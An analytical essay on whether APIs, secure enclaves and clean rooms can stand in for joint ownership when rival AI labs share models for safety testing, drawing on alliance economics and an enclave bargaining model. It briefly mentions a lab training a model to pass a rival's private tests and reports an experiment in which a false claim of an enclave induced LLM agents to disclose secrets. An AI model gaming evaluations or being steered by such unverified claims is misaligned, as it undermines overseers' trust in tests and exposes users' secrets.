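# Technical access controls as a substitute for equity governance when AI labs share models and data for safety research

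## What labs risk when they share, and why economists expect shared ownership

The companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called AI labs, compete for customers, staff and research results. They also have reasons to work together on safety, which here means finding out whether a model behaves as its makers intend and how much harm someone could do with it. A rival with different methods may find faults that a lab's own testers miss, but it may also learn things that help it build a better product. An appropriation hazard is the risk that a partner uses what it learns in a joint project for its own gain, without permission or payment.

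Scholars of business alliances have studied the hazard since the 1980s, mostly in electronics, telecommunications and biotechnology, and many expect firms that face a serious version of it to share ownership. The usual form is an equity joint venture, a separate company that the partners own together and that does the joint work with its own board and staff. AI labs can also use technical controls. A lab can let a partner use a model over a network without handing over the model itself, or two labs can run a test inside hardware that neither can look into. It matters how far such controls can replace shared ownership, because labs that had to found a company together before each safety project would probably run very few of them.

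In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to test each other's models without forming a shared company. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the news in September, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, set out the reported terms. Each company would run its own stress tests on the other's commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive text back while the model stays on its owner's servers. Neither would keep the other's data, and the agreement would be legally binding. A Chinese summary of the same reporting, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, places the talks earlier in the year and notes that the draft left out unreleased models.

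Rai wrote that negotiations were still under way, but two days later Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contracts stage. The word "neared" in the original headline fits Ehsan's version better.

Under the draft, neither lab would have handed over its model weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who holds them run the model without its owner. But API access doesn't protect the tester's prompts, which make up most of a test. If Anthropic sends private prompts to an OpenAI model, they land on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could train its next model to pass the test. The draft's only safeguard against this was a promise not to keep the data.

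### What can leak

A lab that cooperates on safety puts several different assets at risk, and some are much easier to lock up than others.

| What a lab could lose | How a partner could get it | Can the lab lock it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | By receiving a copy, or stealing one from the machine that runs the model | Largely, if the weights stay on the lab's own machines or inside sealed hardware |
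| The model's abilities | By training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation | Only partly, since any useful access yields outputs |
| Private test prompts | By recording what the tester sends | Not with an ordinary API; sealed hardware could do it |
| Training data | By inspecting it, or by getting the model to repeat parts of it | Mostly, as long as nobody outside needs to inspect it |
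| Methods, such as the model's design and training choices | From documents, or from detailed technical outputs | Partly |
| Staff know-how | By working alongside the staff, or hiring them | Hardly at all |

A lab that gives outsiders access to its model can also reveal some of its methods. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access into three grades. Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, the scores that a model gives to each candidate for the next piece of text. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it on new examples. Deeper access allows better tests, because prompting alone can miss a dangerous ability, but it also reveals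 more about the model. For example, a skilled tester can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture that the owner never meant to publish.

Know-how is even harder to protect. Economists call it tacit knowledge when it is held in people and routines and is hard to write down. A researcher who has spent a month with another lab's engineers knows which ideas they tried and abandoned, and no procedure can remove that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar problem with outside evaluators, who may unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one lab they review to the next. They think such leaks are unlikely and the risks manageable. But their evaluators are mostly independent bodies that don't sell competing models, and a rival lab has a much stronger incentive to retain what it learns.

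Research alliances in older industries show the same pattern. Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, list five things a firm can gain from a research partner: hints about its strategy and which ideas are feasible, benchmarking data, the names of key people worth hiring, written knowledge such as designs and formulas, and deep exposure to tacit skills. They argue that the first three leak from almost any alliance. Contracts can protect written knowledge fairly well, and partners can limit exposure of skills by dividing the work so that each does its part in its own facilities. By the same reasoning, even a narrow exchange of tests between AI labs is revealing, because the choice of tests alone shows each lab which dangers the other takes seriously and how it measures them.

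### Why contracts on knowledge fail

The case for shared ownership comes from transaction-cost economics, the theory that firms choose the form of a deal (market, contract, alliance, ownership) that handles its hazards at the lowest cost. The best-known hazard is hold-up. Once a supplier has built a plant that suits only one customer, that customer can press for better terms, so the two may do better as a single firm. *Appropriability hazards and governance in strategic alliances* (Oxley 2009, a reprint of a 1997 article) treats hold-up as one of a wider class of contractual hazards, which also includes the theft of knowledge by a partner.

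The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and that once he has it he has no reason to pay. A lab that describes its secret test in enough detail to persuade a rival of its value has given much of the test away before anyone signs an agreement.

Partners drafting a contract must first specify what each will contribute and what each may do with the results. That is manageable when the work is routine. *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances* (Sampson, 2004) contrasts custom software for industrial clients, which a contract can describe fairly well, with the next generation of integrated circuits, which a contract cannot describe because it does not exist yet. The partners must then monitor each other. Research results depend only loosely on effort, so a firm that sees a disappointing outcome cannot tell whether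 its partner held back its best people or had bad luck. When a partner releases a new product, it is also hard to tell what came out of the alliance and what the partner would have found anyway. Both problems make the contract harder to enforce, since a court needs a clear term and evidence that someone broke it.

Weak enforcement raises the expected gain from cheating, and competition raises it further. Oxley and Sampson observe that when partners sell in the same market, each will use whatever it learns against the other, and sharing knowledge is close to a zero-sum game. Partners can foresee this, so even when nobody cheats, firms keep their best technology and most skilled staff out of the project, and some projects end early because a partner never made the essential contribution.

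Meta released the weights of some models under a licence that forbade military use, and reports later alleged that military users had adopted them anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes from this that legal protection offers little practical security once weights are public. That conclusion concerns open release, where the users are unknown and too many to count. A contract between two named companies with assets to seize is much stronger, but it too can be enforced only after the copy has left the owner's control.

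### What ownership changes

An equity joint venture reduces the partners' incentive to cheat and makes cheating easier to detect, an argument Oxley and Sampson take from a 1989 study by Gary Pisano. Because the partners own the venture together, each loses some of its own money when it withholds resources from the joint work or takes from it, so their interests move closer. Joint ownership also requires the partners to disclose information to each other, which makes it easier for each to see what the other is doing.

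Sampson explains how joint ventures work by comparing them with what she calls pooling contracts, under which firms combine their abilities for a research project without founding a company. Ramtron and Fujitsu had such a contract to develop a memory technology, and each firm managed the work at its own plant. The joint venture of SICPA Industries and Flex Products instead had a committee with equal numbers from both sides, which could assign work only by unanimous vote. Joint ventures can also employ staff directly. When Sumitomo Metal Industries sent employees to its venture with Read Rite, a maker of disk-drive parts, the agreement barred Sumitomo from recalling them without the consent of both the venture's president and the employee. A term like that directly addresses the tacit-knowledge problem, since it governs where the people who hold the knowledge work.

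All of this is expensive. A venture takes longer to set up, its board slows decisions, and its rules can discourage the more unusual ideas. Sampson turns the trade-off into a rule. Let *h* stand for the level of hazard in an alliance, meaning how badly a contract would control leakage and free riding. Under a pooling contract the losses grow as *h* grows. The extra bureaucracy of a joint venture costs roughly the same whatever the hazard. At some threshold, *h\**, the two costs are equal, and the rule follows:

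- if *h* is below *h\**, use a contract;
- if *h* is above *h\**, form an equity joint venture.

Near the threshold a wrong choice costs little. Far from it on either side, the cost is high.

Firms do seem to behave roughly this way. *Appropriability Hazards and Governance in Strategic Alliances* (Oxley, 1997) found that firms in a large sample of alliances chose more hierarchical forms, closer to control by ownership and management authority, when the technology was hard to specify or when the partners did so many things together that monitoring suffered. Sampson then studied whether the choice of form affects what partners gain, as measured by their later patents. She examined 464 research alliances that began between 1991 and 1993 and involved makers of telecommunications equipment. Alliances whose form matched their hazard brought on average 138% more benefit than mismatched ones.

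Surprisingly, firms lost more from a joint venture they did not need than from a contract that left them exposed, and Sampson concluded that contracts were the better choice in all but the most extreme cases. She concedes a weakness in the measure. Nobody can observe *h*, so she estimated it from the features that make firms in general choose a joint venture, such as the number of partners and the breadth of the technology. If firms choose joint ventures for some other reason, the estimate will be wrong. Still, the finding means that an AI lab has to show that its project's hazard is extreme before economists' expectation of shared ownership applies to it.

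Cross-testing between labs is easy to specify ("Run these prompts on this model and report the answers"), which suggests a low *h*, but the partners are direct competitors with little else in common, which suggests a high one. Oxley and Sampson argue that even a joint venture may leave so much hazard between direct competitors that they prefer to share less. A safety test also produces a list of faults and no revenue, so the shared profits that are supposed to align the partners may be missing.

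Partners can also use equity without forming a full joint venture. Robinson and Stuart read 126 contracts under which sponsors paid for early-stage genomics research at small biotechnology companies. Many of the deals with private companies resembled venture capital, in that the sponsor took preferred shares and sometimes a board seat without creating a jointly owned company. Familiarity between partners can also partly replace equity. *Network effects in the governance of strategic alliances* (2006) found that when partners in biotechnology deals were more closely connected through past alliances, equity stakes were smaller and rarer, and pledged funding was higher. Equity was evidently one safeguard among several even in the industries that gave rise to the theory, so technical controls could be another.

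### Four technical controls

Structured access is the oldest of these ideas in AI and the most common. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system that restricts what the user can do and prevents them from getting around the restrictions by altering or rebuilding the system. The idea depends on a model being both a file that people can read and copy and a tool they can use, so its owner can let others use it without giving them the file. The simplest form is API-only access, which withholds the weights, code and training data from the user and lets the owner monitor use and cut it off.

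Shevlane's reason for preferring API access to careful disclosure applies equally to rivals. He argues that no amount of technical information gives the recipient enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Information is also easy to pass on, and the giver cannot take it back. Shevlane was concerned with misuse by the public, not copying by a competitor, but an API addresses both in the same way.

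An API cannot withhold a model's outputs, so a partner can still learn from them, and owners rely on contract terms to cover that risk. In August 2026 OpenAI moved to end the access of Cursor, a coding tool that its rival SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the companies later agreed on stronger protections for the use of models and outputs, and on improvements to OpenAI's own safeguards. The deal, as Reuters described it, combined contractual and technical controls, but it was a commercial agreement between bitter competitors and did not concern safety research.

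The API also withholds the model's parameters from safety researchers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that some work on alignment and on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) requires them. The owner can keep the parameters and offer selected grey-box and white-box tools through the API, but the tester still works at the owner's discretion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists obstacles that include very low query limits, updates in the middle of a test that spoil earlier results, and providers who swap in a weaker version of the model under heavy load without telling anyone.

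A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Two labs could in principle put one side's weights and the other side's prompts into the same enclave and release only the score. This would enforce through hardware what the draft pact between OpenAI and Anthropic left to a promise. Each lab can use a signed statement from the hardware to check remotely which program the enclave is running. The labs would still have to trust the chip's maker and agree beforehand on a program whose results reveal neither side's secrets. Charnock and colleagues count enclaves among the tools that could allow deep access without exposing secrets, but say these tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

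Confidential computing runs programs inside secure enclaves so that data stays protected while in use. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or crossing a network, but a program normally has to decrypt the file to work with it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. An enclave hides data and weights from the cloud company that rents out the servers, from its administrators, and from a partner that hosts another lab's model in its own data centre. Users who are allowed to query a model inside an enclave can still collect its outputs, just as they could over an API.

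A clean room is a controlled room or computing environment where outsiders may inspect material but take away only approved results. A physical clean room may have an escort, no wireless connection and a log of every file opened, while a virtual one is a closed system on a server. The safeguards that Charnock and colleagues borrow from other industries include on-site reading rooms, personnel screening and temporary accounts that expire automatically. *Beyond the Binary* recommends a related but less strict control, the sandbox, in which researchers experiment with a model without access to its raw weights. A clean room is the control to use when a person has to see the material itself, but it is also the most vulnerable to leaks through memory, because inspectors can remember what they learn.

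### Replacing ownership, or needing less of it

In terms of Sampson's threshold, these controls may work in two ways. A control may lower the hazard, *h*, by keeping knowledge out of the exchange. A partner who never receives the weights cannot copy them, and a contract is enough for what remains, but the labs then do without ownership because they have shared less. Or a control may raise the threshold, *h\**, by making contracts better, which would make it a full substitute for ownership. If it allowed each lab to see what the other did with shared knowledge, and stopped a forbidden use before it happened, the labs could share the same sensitive material under a contract when they would previously have needed a joint venture.

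Whether access controls can govern the use of shared knowledge, or only withhold knowledge, affects which collaborations they suit. Controls that only withhold knowledge would suit cross-testing, where the labs want test results and don't need to see inside the model. They would do little for two labs that wanted to develop a safety method together, with engineers from both working on one model's parameters and training recipe. That work requires sharing knowledge, much of it tacit. The ownership argument was built for such cases, since it deals with who employs the people, who shares the gains, and who decides matters the agreement doesn't cover. An assessment of any arrangement between labs should therefore establish what knowledge they shared, and whether the controls governed its later use or only withheld the rest.

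## Research alliances that shared less instead of taking equity

Nobody appears to have compared joint ventures with enclaves, clean rooms or API-only access as ways of protecting a research partnership. The nearest evidence comes from older industries, where firms that feared a leak often signed a contract and kept part of their business out of the joint work. Economists call this narrowing the alliance scope, which is the range of activities and knowledge that partners bring into a project. For example, two chip makers can design a circuit together but build and sell it separately, so neither has to show the other its factory or customer list.

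An access control limits exposure much as narrowing an alliance's scope does. A lab that offers only an API keeps its weights in-house, just as a chip maker can keep its factory private by leaving production out of an alliance. But the chip maker has to give up joint production to do this. Two labs that use an enclave can still run the test together, so they reduce their exposure by more than they reduce their joint work. Studies of alliance scope can therefore show whether firms treat lower exposure as a substitute for ownership, but not how much a technical control would add, because none of them recorded the use of such controls.

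### How 208 alliances limited their scope

Oxley and Sampson treated the scope of an alliance as something the partners choose, whereas earlier researchers had mostly taken it as given and asked which legal form followed from it. They used a commercial database of press reports and company filings to study 208 research alliances that began in 1996 and involved companies in electronics or telecommunications equipment. They coded an alliance as narrow if the partners only did research together and broad if they also manufactured or marketed together. They also recorded whether each alliance was a joint venture or relied on a contract alone.

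About 63% of the alliances covered research alone, and 20% were joint ventures. The correlation between broad scope and joint ventures was 0.21, which corresponds to about 24 joint ventures among the 77 broad alliances and about 18 among the 131 research-only ones. More than half of the sample combined research-only scope with a plain contract. This is odd from an engineering point of view, since studies of product development favour designers, factory staff and marketers working together throughout. Oxley and Sampson argue that joint production and marketing expose a firm's working routines to its partner, and that many firms would rather give up the faster route to market than accept this exposure.

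They set out four expectations:

- Partners that compete in the same end market will choose a narrower scope.
- Partners that all lag behind their industry's leaders will choose a broader one, in the hope of leapfrogging them.
- Overlap in technical expertise could push either way. Similar firms compete for the same specialists, but firms with nothing in common struggle to absorb each other's knowledge.
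- Scope and ownership will act as substitutes. Broad alliances will more often be joint ventures, and joint ventures will more often take on broad work.

Oxley and Sampson had two rough measures of competition: whether the partners' main business had the same four-digit industry code, and whether they had headquarters in the same country. They counted an alliance as one of laggards if no partner appeared on a magazine's 1997 list of the top 100 technology companies. For technical overlap they sorted each firm's patents from the previous four years by class and compared the two lists of counts, *F₁* and *F₂*:

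overlap = (*F₁* · *F₂*) / (|*F₁*| × |*F₂*|)

The numerator multiplies the two firms' patent counts in each class and adds up the products. The denominator adjusts for the size of each list, so a large firm does not score higher merely for having more patents. The score is 0 when the firms have no patent classes in common and 1 when their patents are spread across classes in the same proportions. For example, a firm with 30 patents in one class and 40 in another scores 0.6 against a firm whose patents are all in the class where the first firm has 30. The average in the sample was only 0.08.

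Oxley and Sampson first estimated scope on its own with a probit, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. A negative coefficient means that broad scope is less likely. The coefficient was −0.51 for partners in the same industry, significant only at the 10% level, and −0.55 for partners from the same country, significant at 1%. Alliances of laggards were more likely to be broad (0.44), as were those with more technical overlap (1.77). For an incremental project between two firms with average overlap, no earlier alliance and at least one industry leader, the coefficients imply about a 42% chance of a broad alliance if the firms come from different countries and 23% if they come from the same one. If they are also in the same industry, the chance drops to about 10%.

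Partners in the same industry mostly avoided one particular activity, as a breakdown by type shows.

| What the partners did together | Alliances | Partners in the same industry | Partners from the same country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 131 | 15% | 66% |
| Research and manufacturing | 19 | 26% | 37% |
| Research and marketing | 37 | 0% | 38% |
| All three | 21 | 14% | 67% |

Firms from the same industry did manufacture together, but none of the 37 alliances that added only marketing to research joined such firms. Joint manufacturing depended on technical overlap, which suggests that firms took it on when they were able to. They also protected it with shared ownership. In Oxley and Sampson's estimates of the choice of legal form, broad scope raised the likelihood of a joint venture (estimate 0.68), and nearly all of that effect came from manufacturing (0.99). The effect of marketing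 was small and not significant (0.14).

In the same estimate, partners from the same industry were less likely than other partners to form a joint venture (−1.24, significant at 5%), although the usual theory is that rivals need its protection most.

Scope and legal form may each depend on the other, so Oxley and Sampson also estimated them together. They used a bivariate probit, which allows for hidden factors that affect both choices, and a simultaneous model, which also lets each choice influence the other directly. In the simultaneous model, a joint venture made broad scope more likely (0.63) and broad scope made a joint venture more likely (0.61), both significant at 5%. This is the main evidence that firms use narrow scope and ownership as substitutes.

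The evidence about rivals weakened in both joint models, where the same-industry effect on overall scope was no longer significant, although the same-country effect still was. The same-industry effect on marketing alone remained significant at the 10% level. Oxley and Sampson conclude that direct competitors narrow the scope of their alliances, perhaps because even a joint venture would protect them too little. Their results moderately support the narrowing, but the explanation is their interpretation, since they did not measure how safe firms thought a joint venture would be.

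The sample also included few alliances between rivals, as only 28 of the 208 joined firms from the same industry. Based on the reported averages and correlations, eight of those 28 were broad (29%, against 38% of the rest) and four were joint ventures (14%, against 21% of the rest). Two more joint ventures among the 28 would have closed the joint-venture gap.

Another explanation is that firms in the same industry avoid joint marketing because they fear antitrust authorities, but Oxley and Sampson doubt it. American law had treated joint research leniently since 1984 and extended that treatment to joint production in 1993. Authorities also look harder at joint ventures than at contracts, so fear of antitrust should affect the choice of legal form more than scope, and Oxley and Sampson say that in general it did not. But in their individual estimates, firms from the same industry avoided joint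 ventures more clearly than they avoided broad scope, as they would if they feared antitrust action.

### Do rivals share less or take equity?

In *Choosing Between Safeguards*, Lioukas and Reuer (2020) examined when firms protect themselves by limiting the activities in a research alliance and when they use equity instead. They argued that firms limit scope when an alliance has many partners or crosses borders, because monitoring then becomes cumbersome. They predicted that direct competitors would choose equity, which lets them share knowledge under careful supervision. Data on research alliances in a variety of industries supported the predictions about many partners and about competitors, but Lioukas and Reuer do not claim support for the prediction about borders.

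For rivals, this looks like the opposite of what happened in 1996, when partners from the same industry formed fewer joint ventures than other partners did. The findings conflict partly because the researchers asked different questions. Oxley and Sampson asked separately whether an alliance was broad and whether it was a joint venture, while Lioukas and Reuer asked whether firms preferred equity or a narrow scope as a safeguard. But rivals in 1996 should still have formed more joint ventures if they had preferred equity to a narrow scope.

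The studies may also have used different measures. "Equity-based governance" is broader than "joint venture" and can include a minority stake in the partner. If rivals often protected themselves with minority stakes, Lioukas and Reuer would have counted those as equity, while a study that looked only for joint ventures would have missed them. But the most likely explanation is the small number of rivals in the 1996 sample. Four joint ventures in two industries are weak evidence for a rule about competitors, so the later study probably deserves more weight on this point.

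On Oxley and Sampson's account, two rival AI labs would cut a project down until a contract was enough, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their draft pact. On Lioukas and Reuer's account, they would take equity and share more. Which is right may depend on whether the project still works when cut down. Firms in 1996 could drop joint marketing and still have a research project, so rivals dropped it. A firm that needed its partner's production skills could not drop manufacturing so easily, and it used a joint venture. By that test, labs could cut down an exchange of prompts and answers, but probably not joint work on a training method.

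### What the wrong form cost

These studies record firms' choices, which may have been bad ones. Sampson tried to measure the consequences in 464 telecommunications equipment alliances, of which 399 were contractual and 65 were joint ventures. She estimated each alliance's hazard as the probability, given its features, that firms would choose a joint venture for it. She then counted the patents that each partner applied for in the four years after the alliance began, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited. She estimated this patent output separately for contractual alliances and joint ventures, and corrected for the fact that firms don't choose between them at random.

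With both estimates, she could calculate what a typical firm that had chosen against the prediction would have achieved under the other form. The results below leave out alliances near the boundary between low and high hazard.

| Hazard | Weighted patents under a contract | Weighted patents under a joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 107 | 26 |
| High | 109 | 113 |

Firms that formed an unnecessary joint venture lost about three-quarters of their potential output, while firms that used a contract when they needed a joint venture lost about 4%. The second loss rose to about 10% when Sampson included alliances near the boundary between the two structures. Her introduction gives an average gain of 138% from choosing the right structure, but her detailed results and conclusion put it at about 61%. The lower figure is the better guide, because the higher one is close to a simple average of four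 percentage gaps that range from 4% to 307%.

Sampson thought firms under contract might have protected themselves informally, for instance by giving each partner separate stages of the research. If so, they coped with high hazard partly by sharing less with each other, and access controls would let partners limit sharing more strictly. She also suggested that the benefits of joint ventures may appear after her four-year window, and that bureaucracy harms creative work most. Her result may therefore apply better to joint research on new safety methods than to routine testing, where slow decisions matter less.

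The high-hazard figures are fragile because they must rest on a small group of alliances. Sampson's model predicted the legal form correctly for 86% of alliances, but guessing "contract" every time would have done equally well, so few alliances can have looked more likely than not to be joint ventures. Firms also used joint ventures more for the most modest projects, which adapted existing technology, than for middling ones, so the model rates the modest projects as riskier. Sampson guesses that more of the modest projects crossed borders. An AI lab's deliberately narrow project might therefore score as hazardous for reasons unrelated to leaks.

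Patents are also a poor measure of appropriation. A firm that takes its partner's ideas may patent more as a result, and the partner may patent less. Because Sampson counted the output of both firms, the first firm's gain could hide its partner's loss. Rival labs care mostly about who ends up with the knowledge, and a contract that looks harmless on average could still be ruinous for one of them.

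### Contracts gain ground on joint ventures

The advantage of ownership can also shrink as an industry changes. *Open Innovation Norms and Knowledge Transfer in Interfirm Technology Alliances* (Frankort, 2013) studied pairs of allied firms in American information technology between 1980 and 1999, using 1,888 observations that each covered one pair in one year. The outcome was knowledge transfer, measured by the overlap between the partners' patent classes in the following year, with the same formula that Oxley and Sampson used for expertise.

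The overlap was on average 0.126 higher under joint ventures than under contracts, a sizeable gap given that the overlap's standard deviation was 0.192. The gap narrowed as alliances became more common in the industry, because transfer under contracts rose with the number of new alliances while transfer under joint ventures showed no significant change. The shift was strongest in software. Frankort estimated that two-partner joint ventures there transferred about 5.5 times as much knowledge as two-partner contracts in 1980, but only about 1.2 times as much in 1999. The shift was weaker in microelectronics, and there was no significant shift in computers or telecommunications equipment.

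Frankort attributes the change to reputation. As firms came to depend on alliances, cheating one partner put future partnerships at risk, and news of it spread faster through a more connected industry. Joint ventures gained less because they already had boards and shared profits to discourage cheating. If he is right, conditions outside an agreement can partly replace ownership as a deterrent, and a lab that copied from a testing partner would find it harder to get another one.

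Frankort measured the norm of collaboration only by counting new alliances, and many other things changed in software over the same twenty years. For example, American courts strengthened patent protection, which would also have made firms more willing to share under a contract. Frankort controlled for firm size and general changes over time, and the differences between sectors fit his account, but they don't rule out other explanations. His outcome, how alike two firms' patents became, also doesn't separate knowledge that a firm shared willingly from knowledge that it meant to keep but its partner absorbed. A contract that transfers almost as much as a joint venture may therefore also leak almost as much. An access control should limit the unwanted part of the transfer, but nobody can tell from patent classes how large that part was.

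### More than two labs

Lioukas and Reuer's result suggests that members of a testing body serving several labs would sooner limit what they shared than take equity in it, because each additional partner makes a joint venture harder to supervise. But in both earlier studies of telecommunications and electronics, alliances with more than two partners were more likely to be joint ventures, and Oxley and Sampson found no sign that such alliances had a narrower scope.

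That habit may have reduced patenting. In Sampson's estimates, firms in multi-partner joint ventures produced only about a fifth of the weighted patents of firms in two-partner ones, other things equal. Under contracts, the number of partners made no significant difference. She thought large groups may do better when each member can make its own decisions. Her sample of joint ventures was small, so the size of the difference is doubtful, but the result is consistent with Lioukas and Reuer's argument about cumbersome monitoring.

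How partners deal with each other also matters. *Governance in multilateral R & D alliances* (Li, Eden and colleagues, 2012) examined 2,423 research alliances, 733 of which had more than two partners. Among three-partner alliances, equity was more common in nets, where all the partners deal with each other, than in chains, where each partner is linked to the next. Multi-partner alliances whose legal form matched the paper's prediction also lasted longer, although a long life is only an indirect sign that an alliance protected its members' knowledge.

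Labs could use access controls instead of jointly owning a research body. If each lab dealt only with the body's own testers, through an API, no lab would learn directly from another, and the members would have less reason to own the body together. Information could still leak through the testers, who would know something about every lab's models.

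## A model in which a secure enclave replaces the non-disclosure agreement

The alliance studies recorded no technical controls, so the most direct argument that hardware can stop a partner from taking knowledge is theoretical. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) analysed a negotiation between an inventor with a secret and an investor who might pay for it. They argue that a secure enclave with AI agents inside it can replace a non-disclosure agreement without relying on a court to punish a breach afterwards.

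### Why the inventor keeps quiet

In the model, a seller has a secret worth ω, a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. She chooses an amount ω̂, between 0 and ω, to disclose to a buyer, who won't invest without seeing something. She can develop the undisclosed part herself, but earns only a fraction α₀ of its value. Once the buyer has seen ω̂, he can pay a price *P* or use what he has learned without paying.

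| What the buyer does | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pays *P* and invests | *P* + α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ − *P* |
| Takes the idea without paying | α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ |

The buyer is always better off by *P* if he takes the idea. The seller foresees this and discloses nothing, so she earns α₀ω and he earns zero. If the secret is worth 0.8 and she can realise half of that alone, she earns 0.4, and the other 0.4 that an investor could have helped her earn is lost. This is a game-theoretic version of Arrow's problem, in which a buyer has no reason to pay for information he has already seen.

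In the game, a buyer who takes the idea pays no damages, so legal protection is worthless. Stephenson and colleagues justify this assumption by the cost of proving misuse in court. But two AI labs with a binding contract would be better protected than this seller, so the game overstates how much an enclave would improve on their existing options.

### The same sale inside an enclave

In the second version of the game, the seller and the buyer each send a software agent into the enclave to negotiate for them:

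1. Both sides agree to use the enclave. If either refuses, they play the original game.
2. The buyer gives his agent a budget, and the seller gives hers the secret.
3. The seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller at the same time.
5. If either agent walks away, the enclave deletes the secret and the record of the negotiation.

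The buyer's agent can now inspect the whole secret, but the buyer cannot keep it unless he pays. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from the deal equally, which is the standard Nash bargaining solution. The seller must receive at least the α₀ω she could earn alone, and she also gets half of what remains. Her share of the total value is therefore

θ = (1 + α₀) / 2

and the price is *P* = θω. Their theorem states that, if the agents serve their owners faithfully and the enclave is secure enough for a secret of that value, the only equilibrium is full disclosure and a sale at this price. Both sides strictly prefer it to the original outcome.

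In the example, θ is 0.75 and the price is 0.6. The seller earns 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the buyer earns 0.2 instead of nothing. The theorem needs α₀ to be below 1, a condition that Stephenson and colleagues leave out, because a seller who can realise the full value alone (α₀ = 1) gains nothing from a buyer, with or without an enclave.

Real agents make mistakes, so the paper also adds a random error to the buyer's offer. If the offer is too low, the seller's agent rejects it and the deal fails. If it is too high, the budget cap limits the loss. With θ at 0.6, the buyer still expects a profit as long as the errors stay within 0.6 in either direction, or within 0.4 if his agent has no budget cap. These limits shrink as the seller's alternatives improve, and with θ at 0.75 they are 0.29 with the cap and 0.25 without it.

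*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) had already tested the underlying idea in a simulated digital marketplace. AI agents inspected information on behalf of buyers and forgot whatever they did not buy. Buyers got better results when their agents could inspect information before paying for it.

### How real AI agents behaved

The theorem requires a seller's agent that reveals everything when disclosure is safe and nothing when it isn't. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether current language models behave this way. A language model cannot observe the machine it runs on and must rely on the text it receives, so Bottazzi and Park varied that text and measured how much each model revealed.

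Bottazzi and Park had ten commercial models each play the seller's agent for ten inventions, while a buyer's agent asked for the full technical details. They tested four scenarios. In the first, they told the seller's agent that there was no enclave and that messages might leak. In the second, they told it that it was inside an enclave. In the other two, they told it the same thing and required it to call a tool that checked the enclave's certificate. The check passed in one and failed in the other. They ran every combination five times, for 2,000 runs in all, and had another AI model score each reply from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed).

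| What the agent learned | Average of ten models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enclave | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Enclave claimed, no check | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Enclave claimed, check passed | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Enclave claimed, check failed | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

According to the theory, disclosure scores should be 0 without an enclave and 1 with a verified one. The models revealed too much without an enclave and mostly too little with a verified one, although every prompt included a summary of Stephenson and colleagues' argument. A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models, by 40% to 99%. A passed check increased it in seven and reduced it in three. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can reliably detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety.

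The design of the test may explain some of the odd results. The prompt told agents to balance progress on the deal against the risk of leaks, whereas the seller in the theory would tell her agent to disclose everything. When the check passed, more than half of the replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed nothing. These older models may have struggled with the extra step of calling a tool, rather than distrusted the certificate. Bottazzi and Park did not use a real enclave, which saved money and time. They note that a repeat inside a real one would be hard to score, because the enclave would hide the agents' replies.

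An unsupported claim of safety raised average disclosure by 0.14, while a passed check added only another 0.02. This result is more worrying for a lab because anyone who controls an agent's prompt could exploit it by falsely claiming to run an enclave. Instead of letting its agent decide whether to trust the enclave, each lab can use ordinary software to check the enclave's certificate before it sends anything in, and then instruct the agent to disclose freely.

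Even then, agents may not use the protection well. In an earlier experiment by Bottazzi and Park, language models played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Players who could negotiate in protected zones formed fewer and weaker alliances than players who could not.

### How valuable a secret the enclave can protect

The theorem also depends on nobody finding it profitable to break the enclave. Here the company that operates the enclave, not the buyer, might steal the secret. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among enclaves run by several providers and encrypting it so that *k* of them must combine their shares to read it.

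Suppose *k* providers conspire, and each is detected with probability *p*, independently of the others. They escape only if nobody is detected, which has probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and each then gains an equal share, ω/*k*. Otherwise each pays a penalty *C*. The theft does not pay if the expected gain is no larger than the expected penalty:

(1 − *p*)ᵏ · ω/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) · *C*

Multiplying both sides by *k* and dividing by (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives the largest value that the enclaves can protect:

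ω ≤ *k* · *C* · (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ

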